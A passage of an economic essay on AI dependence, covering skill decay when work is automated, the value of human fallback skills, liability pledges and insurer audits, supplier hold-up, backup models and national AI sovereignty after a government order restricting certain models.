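Suppose d = 0.05 and φ = 1. If the machine fails 10% of the time, a third of the work has to pass through people. If it fails only 2% of the time, the share rises to 71%. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, calls this the reliability paradox. A more reliable machine gives people fewer chances to learn from its mistakes, so they have to take part in more of the work to see enough failures.

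A firm that ignores this could lose skill faster after an upgrade. Suppose the machine does 90% of a standard workload correctly, a developer could do 70% alone, and a fifth of the work passes through the developer each month. After a year, the share the developer could do alone falls to about 65% if the machine still fails 10% of the time, and to about 60% if an upgrade cuts its failure rate to 2%.

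The paradox depends heavily on assuming that people learn only from failures. Singh and colleagues also give a general formula that allows for other kinds of learning. The table shows the share of work that keeps skill constant under three assumptions. The middle column adds a fixed amount of learning, 0.1 on the model's scale, for all the work that passes through people.

| How often the machine fails | People learn only from failures | People also learn a little from all their work | People learn by working with a machine that works |
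|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 19% | 5% |
| 2% | 71% | 29% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 33% | 5% |

If people learn a little from ordinary work, the share still rises as the machine improves, but never goes above a third. If people learn by working with a functioning machine, its failure rate makes no difference.

The assumption that people learn only from failures seems too strict for most jobs. A developer who repairs a routine fault by hand gets practice whether or not the agent would have got it right. If working a case without the AI taught as much as a real failure, switching the AI off for about one case in 21 would be enough. That supports Bainbridge's advice to include some manual control in every shift. But the failures that matter most may be unlike routine work, and practice on easy cases would prepare people poorly for them.

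Singh and colleagues mention several ways firms can provide the practice: settings without AI, a minimum number of unaided cases before a worker gets access, and a rule that workers commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI on it.

The speeds of learning and decay are also uncertain. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) puts the share at 92% for radiology, where the machine fails 10% of the time, and 75% for software, where it fails 30% of the time. Those figures imply that skills decay about 20 times as fast, relative to learning, as in the example above. They are calibrations based on other people's research, not measurements of how quickly radiologists or programmers forget.

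Another weakness is that skill in this model changes in proportion to the gap between the worker and the machine. The model therefore implies that the weakest workers lose the most skill and that a worker as good as the machine loses none. In Poland, detection rates fell furthest at the centres that had the best rates to begin with. That may have been chance, but it doesn't support the idea that experts are safe from losing skill.

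### What a firm would pay for

Keeping people involved costs output now, because the machine does the work better. To see whether it is worth it, suppose a month's work is worth $100,000 if all of it is correct. One point of skill means that a person could do one percentage point more of it correctly alone, so a point is worth $1,000 in a month when the machine doesn't work at all. Suppose also that passing all the work through people moves output 1% of the way from the machine's level to theirs. In the model, ignoring wages and the delay before the skill is useful,

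cost of one more point of skill = 0.01 / (φπ + d) × $1,000

value of that point next month = π × $1,000.

| How often the machine fails | Cost of one more point of skill | Value as a fallback next month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $67 | $100 |
| 2% | $143 | $20 |

When the machine gets more reliable, the same skill costs about twice as much to build and is worth a fifth as much. The firm would invest in the skill with the less reliable machine and stop investing with the more reliable one. The model has only two periods, so it understates the value of skills that last. A point worth $20 a month would repay its $143 cost in a little over seven months. In the paper's example of a firm that does invest, the machine fails 45% of the time at first and 35% later, far more often than most firms would accept from a machine working alone.

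A firm that invests in maintaining its workers' skills gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most room to improve and the lowest wages. It doesn't train anyone beyond the level needed to take over when the machine is unavailable.

The choice changes if workers can leave. Singh and colleagues assume that two firms pay the same market wage, so they compete through how much their jobs teach. A developer might prefer the firm that still lets people write code, because that skill will raise their pay elsewhere. This gives a firm a reason to offer practice even if it doesn't need the fallback. Competition also shifts practice towards workers who are nearly as good as the machine, since involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill adds most to their future wages. Beginners may then get the least practice.

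Trained workers also take their skill with them when they leave. If workers give little thought to what a job teaches when choosing one, the firm loses part of its investment without attracting many people, so it provides less practice than it would if nobody could leave. One firm may even invest in training while the other hires the people it trained. The paper has no data on which of these effects is larger in practice.

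Workers and firms can also lose skill knowingly. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, Caosun and Aral (2026) use a model to show that somebody who looks ahead may still choose a level of AI use that leads to a long-run loss of skill. Caosun and Aral call this an augmentation trap. Suppose a tool earns a firm $1,000 a month from today, but the lost skill will cost $1,500 a month starting in three years. A firm that discounts the future by 15% a year would take the tool, and would eventually be $500 a month worse off than if it had refused. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the people who accept the gain also bear the later loss.

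The loss may extend beyond any one firm. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) describes a 2026 model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which society's stock of knowledge can collapse, but only if AI agents are accurate enough and people's own effort responds strongly to them. Athey and colleagues also worry about falling effort, but in this model that effort might have produced knowledge that others could use.

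### When the machine goes altogether

Singh and colleagues count an unavailable machine as a failed one, so π covers both wrong answers and unavailable machines, which require very different preparation. Suppose a company handles 1,000 cases a week, and a person can do ten a week by hand.

| | Machine fails on one case in 50 | Machine is gone for one week in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases that need people | 2% | 2% |
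| Cases for people in an ordinary week | 20 | 0 |
| Cases for people in the worst week | 20 | 1,000 |
| People needed in the worst week | 2 | 100 |

A company with two excellent specialists can handle scattered machine failures but would be nearly helpless if the machine were withdrawn entirely. Some of the work could wait a week, but much less of it could wait for months. Keeping the two specialists in practice doesn't help much, because two people are too few to do the work. A second supplier would reduce the number of people the company needs, as long as that supplier's machine was still available.

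People also need a different kind of skill when the machine is withdrawn than when it fails on a single case. A single failure leaves them with a case that was too hard for the machine. After a withdrawal, most cases are ordinary ones the machine would have handled easily, and the main difficulty is getting through them fast enough. Routinely doing the work by hand prepares people well for this. If they only step in when the machine fails, they may get no practice before it is withdrawn.

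A machine's accuracy on single cases does not show how likely somebody is to withdraw it. The order on Claude Fable 5 had nothing to do with the quality of its answers to customers, and it did not cover the weaker Opus 4.8. If governments worry most about the most capable models, a team that upgrades could have fewer errors but a higher risk of losing the model.

In the example above, a 2% chance of losing the machine for a whole month adds about $20 to the value of a point of skill, however reliable the machine is on single cases. If the machine fails on 2% of cases, this doubles the value to about $40. As the machine's failure rate approaches zero, so does the value of skill for correcting its mistakes, but skill is still worth about $20 a point as protection against losing the machine.

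Even this probably understates the value, because in the model the firm pays a fixed market wage. When one firm's machine makes a mistake, the firm can often borrow an expert from elsewhere. If a widely used AI model disappeared, every firm that depended on it would be looking for the same experts at once.

### A skill that buyers can't see

A firm would invest more in fallback skill if its customers paid for it, but customers usually can't tell which firms have it. Bauer observes in *The Institutional Window* that once AI makes everyone's work look good, the work no longer shows whether the person who signed it could catch the machine's errors. The paper cites a study by Galdin and Silbert, which found that written applications in an online labour market became almost useless for predicting whether a worker would complete the job successfully after large language models arrived.

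Suppose two web agencies use the same coding agent, which makes a serious error on one job in ten. An error that gets through costs the customer $10,000. One agency keeps its developers in practice, and they catch 80% of these errors. The other doesn't, and its developers catch 30%. On average, errors cost the first agency's customers $200 a job and the second's $700, so the practice saves customers $500 a job and costs the agency $300. But the finished websites look equally good, so customers pay both agencies the same, and the first agency earns $300 less per job.

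*Three Ceilings* discusses a possible solution, in which the provider promises to pay if an error gets through. Suppose customers can prove fault half the time. A pledge of $20,000 then covers their loss on average, and costs the two agencies different amounts:

| Cost per job | Practised agency | Unpractised agency |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping developers in practice | $300 | $0 |
| Expected payments under the pledge | $200 | $700 |
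| Total | $500 | $700 |

Customers who would otherwise expect an unpractised agency should be willing to pay up to $700 extra for the pledge. At any extra price between $500 and $700, the practised agency makes money by offering the pledge, while the unpractised one would lose money. Customers can therefore tell from the pledge which agency has kept the skill, and the extra they pay rewards the agency for keeping it.

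Bauer argues that three things limit such pledges. One is the difficulty of proving fault, because customers who check the work with a model that shares the coding agent's blind spots will miss some of the same errors. If 60% of the errors are of a kind that models have in common, and the customer's model shares the blind spot in 40% of those, the chance of proving fault falls from 50% to 38% and the pledge has to rise to about $26,000.

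Contract law is another limit. US courts generally enforce agreed damages only if they are roughly in line with the loss, so the agency might be unable to promise much more than $10,000. English courts have allowed more, and German law gives businesses a good deal of freedom in contracts they negotiate individually. The agency also has to be able to pay, so a $20,000 pledge is worth less than that if the firm has only $15,000.

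Professional insurance normally provides most of the money behind such pledges, but standard policy terms that exclude harm from generative AI became available to US insurers in January 2026. Bauer estimates the effect for six kinds of job in four countries. With moderate overlap between the models that do the work and those that check it, pledges could work in 12 of the 24 combinations if insurance pays, and in four if it doesn't. Bauer assumes that every policy has the exclusion and that firms' own capital is 15% of what their insurance used to cover. If that capital were 25%, pledges could still work in ten. Some insurers have started to sell separate cover for AI liability, which would also reduce the effect.

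### What insurers could check

More insurance won't help customers tell the agencies apart if the insurer can't tell them apart either. If the insurer charges both agencies the average cost of the pledge, $450, the practised agency pays $750 a job in all and the unpractised one pays $450, so the unpractised agency can offer the pledge more cheaply.

Bauer argues in *Insuring the Fallback* that insurers should therefore audit how their customers keep people in practice. An insurer can inspect training logs, drills and staffing rosters that a client would never see. In the model, the range of jobs for which one pledge can separate good providers from bad is proportional to at most

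provider's own capital + (1 + insurer's mark-up) × chance that the audit identifies the provider × insurer's capital.

If a firm pledges $1 million of its own money and $9 million from an insurer that never audits it, it gets no more from the pledge than it would from $1 million alone. If the insurer does audit, the audit tells good firms from bad half the time, and the insurer adds no mark-up, the figure rises to $5.5 million. Audit results may also leak to clients, for example through tender documents, and a good enough audit would then make the pledge unnecessary. That seems good for clients, who might do better to ask for the audit in the first place.

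Bauer's papers are theoretical. They use plausible numbers to show where a pledge could work, but they don't test whether clients respond to one. Bauer also runs a compliance consultancy and has written a book that draws on this research. The basic argument is still sound, because a promise that costs firms without a skill more than firms with it can reveal which firms have the skill.

Pledges against errors, however, give an agency little reason to prepare for losing the machine. An agency whose developers stay in practice might need only two of them to catch nearly every mistake, but twenty to meet its deadlines by hand. A pledge to deliver on time without the machine would be closer to what customers need, and they could easily prove that the agency had missed a deadline.

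Such a pledge would be hard to insure. If 1,000 agencies each have a 1% chance of a claim in a year, for unrelated reasons, the insurer can expect about ten claims annually. If all of them depend on the same model, the insurer might have no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. It would need far more capital, and it would have to audit the size of an agency's staff as well as their skill. It could check both by asking the agency to do a day's work with the machine switched off.

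## How to organise work around a machine that may be withdrawn

A team can use the same test to work out whether reorganising around a machine is worth the risk. As an illustration, suppose a web agency completes 100 small jobs a day by its old method. After reorganising around a coding agent, it completes 140 a day, but only 40 on days when the agent is missing, because it has fewer developers and they are out of practice. If the agent is available for a share *a* of the time, the average is

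140a + 40(1 − a) = 40 + 100a.

Reorganising therefore increases output if the agent is available more than 60% of the time. At 95% availability, the agency averages 135 jobs a day. The threshold is higher if the agency can do fewer jobs without the agent, rising to 67% if it can do only 20 a day and 71% if it can do none.

Developers who keep in practice could act as a reserve and raise output from 40 to 90 jobs on days when the machine is unavailable. At 95% availability, the reserve would add an average of 50 × 5% = 2.5 jobs a day, so the agency should pay up to the value of 2.5 jobs a day to maintain it.

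### One long loss or many short ones

Losing the machine once for 19 days in a year also leaves availability at about 95%, the same as losing those hours a few at a time, but the difference matters to clients. Suppose the agency works every day of the year, has promised clients 120 jobs a day, and pays a penalty equal to the price of one job for each job it misses.

If the lost hours are spread evenly, the agency loses the agent for about 25 minutes of each eight-hour day. It still completes about 135 jobs a day and pays no penalties. If they come all at once, it misses 80 jobs a day for 19 days and pays penalties on all 1,520, an average of 4.2 a day over the year. A reserve would cut the misses to 570. Counting the penalties it avoids, the reserve is now worth about 5.2 jobs a day, twice as much as before.

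A long loss does give the agency time to respond. If its output recovered by five jobs each day until it was back at 100, the penalties would fall by about half.

Nobody knows next year's availability, and an agency that has never lost its agent may overestimate it. But in this example, ignoring penalties, the agency could lose the agent for up to 146 days a year and still do better than with its old method. The risk of withdrawal is therefore a stronger reason to limit how far output falls when the agent is withdrawn than to refuse to reorganise.

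### How a supplier gains power over its customers

These calculations leave out the supplier's prices, which may change once the agency depends on the supplier. Economists use the term hold-up for a supplier's power to worsen the terms after a customer has made investments that are expensive to reverse, and customers can have the same power over suppliers.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a publisher who agrees to pay the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then claim that business is poor and demand a price just above $3,500. The owner could lose up to $2,000 a day this way, but would still do better to accept than to change customers.

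The owner can also pressure the publisher by inventing breakdowns or maintenance costs, if the publisher can't quickly find another press. Klein and colleagues suggest this is why newspapers usually own their presses and book publishers usually don't. A newspaper has to come out the next day, while a book can wait for a press elsewhere in the country. Similarly, an agency that uses AI to answer customers live is more exposed to this pressure than one that uses it to write a monthly report.

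A buyer can come to depend on one supplier even if many competed for the contract. Williamson (1979) explains in *Transaction-Cost Economics* that the buyer and the winning bidder train people for the work and develop a shared language, until neither can easily replace the other. He borrows an example from Michael Polanyi, who watched a new machine in a Hungarian factory fail for a year to make a single flawless light bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. Instructions that work well with one AI model may similarly fail with another that is just as capable.

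The agency's bargaining position depends on what it could do if it refused the supplier's price. Measuring everything in jobs a day, suppose a second supplier would charge 10 and get the team to 130:

| What the agency could do instead | What that would leave it with | Most it would pay its supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its old method, before reorganising | 100 | 40 |
| Manage without a machine, after reorganising | 40 | 100 |
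| Use its reserve | 90 | 50 |
| Switch to the second supplier | 120 | 20 |

At any price above 40, the agency would be worse off than if it had never reorganised. The reserve lowers the maximum price the supplier could charge from 100 to 50, even if the machine never fails. The reserve is therefore worth more than the 2.5 jobs a day in the first calculation.

The limit of 100 applies only in the short run, because the agency could eventually go back to its old method. Klein and colleagues also point out that a firm that exploits one customer may lose future business. An AI supplier with published prices can't easily single out one agency, but losing one would barely affect it, so the dependence is less mutual than in Williamson's account. Customers are more likely to face changes that apply to everyone, such as higher prices, lower usage limits or the retirement of a model.

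### Which investments tie a team down

Prompts tuned to one model tie a team to that model's supplier, but the team can often rewrite them in days. The time needed to replace integrations, the connections between a model and a team's other software, varies much more. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

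Staff cuts make a team dependent on having some machine, but not on any particular supplier. An agency that has dismissed half its developers can still use competition between two suppliers to get better terms, but would be in serious trouble if it lost both. Job design can make a team partly dependent on a particular model, because a developer who spends a year reviewing one model's code learns its typical mistakes, and only part of that knowledge would carry over to another model.

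### What contracts leave out

Klein and colleagues explain why an agency would struggle to settle everything in advance with a long contract: listing every possible event is expensive, nobody can foresee them all, and going to court is slow. Even a supplier that would lose the case can threaten to stop work while the court considers it. *Asset Specificity and Holdups* (Klein, 2009) adds that negotiating the contract is also costly, because each side wants both protection from hold-up and gaps it could exploit later.

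Grossman and Hart (1986) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that whoever owns an asset decides what the contract doesn't cover. If a publisher wants an extra print run that isn't in the contract, the owner of the press can refuse. The two may still agree on a price, but the owner will get a larger share of the gain. A contract for an AI model may not say whether the supplier can tighten the safeguards or retire the model, and the supplier will then decide.

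In Grossman and Hart's model, people who expect to lose part of the gain invest less at the start. The risk of hold-up can therefore do harm even if nobody attempts it. The agency might stay at 100 jobs a day because it fears what its supplier would charge at 140.

Most gaps in a contract do little damage. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) argues that the serious ones mainly concern rare, large disturbances. The June order on Claude Fable 5 was such a disturbance, and a contract promising access could not have made it lawful for Anthropic to provide the model.

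### Comparing the protections

A team can combine several protections, which cover different losses:

| Protection | Losses it covers | Main cost | Effect on people's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Outages, price rises and orders that affect only one supplier | Another subscription and regular testing | They decide which machine does what |
| Downloaded model on the team's own machines | Nearly all, including loss of the internet | Hardware, upkeep and often a weaker model | They take over decisions the supplier used to make |
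| Contract terms | Price rises and retirements | Negotiation and perhaps a higher price | Little change |
| Portable specifications and tests | None alone, but they speed up every switch | Time to write them and some lost performance | They make more of their judgements in advance |

In the agency example, a second supplier that keeps output at 130 on bad days adds an average of 4.5 jobs a day before its fee, provided the two suppliers never fail together. It also makes the reserve of developers less valuable. If both suppliers were unavailable at once 1% of the time, the reserve would add an average of only half a job a day, or somewhat more if those days were clustered.

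A second supplier may also save money. DoorDash sends simpler tasks to Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *因使用中国Kimi写代码，美国最大外卖平台 DoorDash 被调查* (杨, 2026), DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang said that in internal tests, Kimi K2.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 together performed better and cost less than a pair of other Anthropic models. But models that divide the work can back each other up only if each can do the other's share.

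Two products may also depend on the same model without their customers knowing. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. According to IANS, this became public only after an independent developer identified it.

Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, the numerical values it learned in training. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing and has no commercial agreement with it. A developer can't switch off a copy that a customer already has, or raise its price. In Grossman and Hart's terms, control over that copy has largely passed to the customer, within the limits of the licence.

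But a team also needs somewhere to run the model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, its 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026. Few small agencies could afford that. Most would run a smaller model or rent computers, as Airbnb does. If they rented, a failure at the hosting company would stop their work until they moved the model elsewhere. A team that runs its own model also has to decide when to update it, how to secure it and which requests it should refuse.

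Contract terms work best against changes the supplier itself makes. For example, DoorDash would want six months' notice before a supplier retired a model that takes six months to replace. With only thirty days' notice, it would have no replacement for about five months. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend clauses on notice and transition, but only "where these can be obtained", and a small agency usually has to accept the standard terms. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) quotes the founder Alex Szabo, who advises companies to plan a second model into the contract. A second model would help more with a government order than a promise from the first supplier would.

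Portable specifications and tests describe what a piece of work has to achieve without relying on the habits of one model. Williamson's Nobel lecture describes the economic trade-off, in which a buyer can redesign a product to depend less on one supplier but loses some performance. Suppose the agency loses its main supplier for 19 days a year and has a second one ready. It needs ten days to adapt if its instructions are tuned to the first model, and one day if they are portable. Portable instructions therefore give it nine more days at 130 jobs instead of 40, a gain of 810 jobs a year. The agency should accept them if they reduce its output by less than about 2.3 jobs on each normal day.

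The developers in Hua's study had little to adapt when they lost Fable 5 after three days, and they mostly went back to an older model. A team that had spent a year tuning its instructions would gain more from making them portable between models. A temporary developer could also use the specifications if no model were available. Writing specifications moves judgement to the start of the work, but somebody still has to notice what they leave out, such as the possibility that a shopper can edit a discount code.

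Whichever protections a team chooses, it has to practise using them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, and an open-weight model as a further fallback. For critical work, they also recommend testing the switch regularly. All this would be excessive for most web agencies, but reasonable for a hospital or a power company.

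### What lawyers told companies to check

The June order also raised legal questions for customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide from that month, suggests that companies:

- find every tool that could send requests to a restricted model, including sales software and automated agents;
- check whether foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could use the model, directly or through those tools;
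- block or redirect the requests;
- record when access stopped and which model replaced it;
- ask vendors whether they might still be sending requests to the restricted model.

The checks on foreign staff exist because US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. This is called a deemed export. An agency might therefore have had a compliance problem if its French contractor used a sales tool that called Fable 5, even if the agency didn't know the tool used the model.

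Anthropic disabled the models for everyone in June, which made most of these duties unnecessary. They would matter more if a supplier kept serving American customers, who might then have to keep their own foreign staff from using the models. McCann describes the case as formal confirmation that the deemed export rule covers models people use online. That seems too strong, since Woodward and Rogoyski report that the order stretched existing doctrine, which had generally not treated foreign access to US online software as an export.

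The duties can also conflict with the protections. Software that automatically moves work to another model during an outage might pick a restricted one, or send a client's data to a supplier the client hasn't approved. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check customer commitments, data rules, testing procedures and industry regulations before they switch. A team that does this only after losing its main model may be unable to use its backup for days, so teams should approve backups in advance.

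### Whether countries should build their own

No firm's contract could have prevented the June order, and governments outside the US have asked whether they should have their own AI. In their August 2026 paper, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national defence against cyberattacks, and that the order showed another state can cut off that access within days. They say the US and China control about 90% of the computing power behind leading AI. They compare the situation to satellite navigation, where Europe built Galileo because the US, though an ally, could deny others the use of GPS.

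But they conclude that most countries can't realistically train models to match the leaders. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and they expect single runs to exceed $1 billion by 2027. The computing needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so a country that waited two years could match today's leading models with about an eighth of the computing, but it would then be two years behind.

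They suggest that countries instead build enough capacity to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services, which would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They also recommend that countries train people to test and operate the models, and negotiate for the US to publish its criteria and consult them before any future restriction.

Europe's plans are more ambitious. Woodward and Rogoyski describe InvestAI, a European Union programme that aims to raise €200 billion and includes four or five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 AI processors each. Even five would have about 500,000 processors in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 already at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site.

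Critics of self-reliance argue that it leads to weaker tools and new dependencies. Europe would still import the processors, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but still relies on American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China.

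The agency's figures give a rough idea of when a weaker home-built model is worth having. Suppose the home-built model allows 110 jobs a day and is always available. Replacing the foreign model with it would lower the average from 135 jobs a day to 110, and would be better only if the foreign model were available less than 70% of the time. Keeping it as a backup would add 3.5 jobs a day. A backup would also strengthen a country's bargaining position, as the reserve did for the agency, because a government that can manage without a foreign model has less reason to accept conditions on its use. The comparison understates the danger of losing access during a war or a wave of cyberattacks, when a country would need the model most.

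The June order may also have been a one-off, since the US restored access within weeks and its AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse powers they have tried once. One case isn't enough to tell who is right, but running existing models costs so much less than training new ones that even a small risk of losing access could justify the expense.

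The cheapest fallback for many countries and companies is a Chinese open-weight model, but some American politicians regard that as a dependency too. In November, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published their *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on American companies' use of these models. The committees also examined whether American firms have to choose between expensive US models and cheap Chinese ones. The chairs concluded that US developers had yet to match the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility.

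The chairs compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone companies kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. The comparison is only partly convincing, because DoorDash said it could leave most of its Chinese models almost at once, and no phone company could replace its masts that quickly. The chairs argue more convincingly that models are harder to trace than equipment, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

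They also warn that the terms are changing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such limits wouldn't affect copies that companies already have, but those companies could fall behind competitors using newer models.

How much capability a country gives up by relying on open-weight models changes quickly. In a July test by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of software attack in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. By September, according to the House report, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general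 release five months earlier. Such a capable fallback would help defenders, but attackers can also download it and remove its safeguards.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the chairs' 12 recommendations. They want the government to support American open-weight models, require an "AI bill of materials" identifying the models behind a product, and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A bill of materials would also help a team find out whether its two suppliers depend on the same model.

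The proposed bar could leave some firms less protected. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if the US restricts its allies' access to American models and their use of Chinese open-weight models, it could control both a country's main model and its fallback. An American contractor would have a similar problem on federal work, unless an American open-weight model was good enough to replace its main model.
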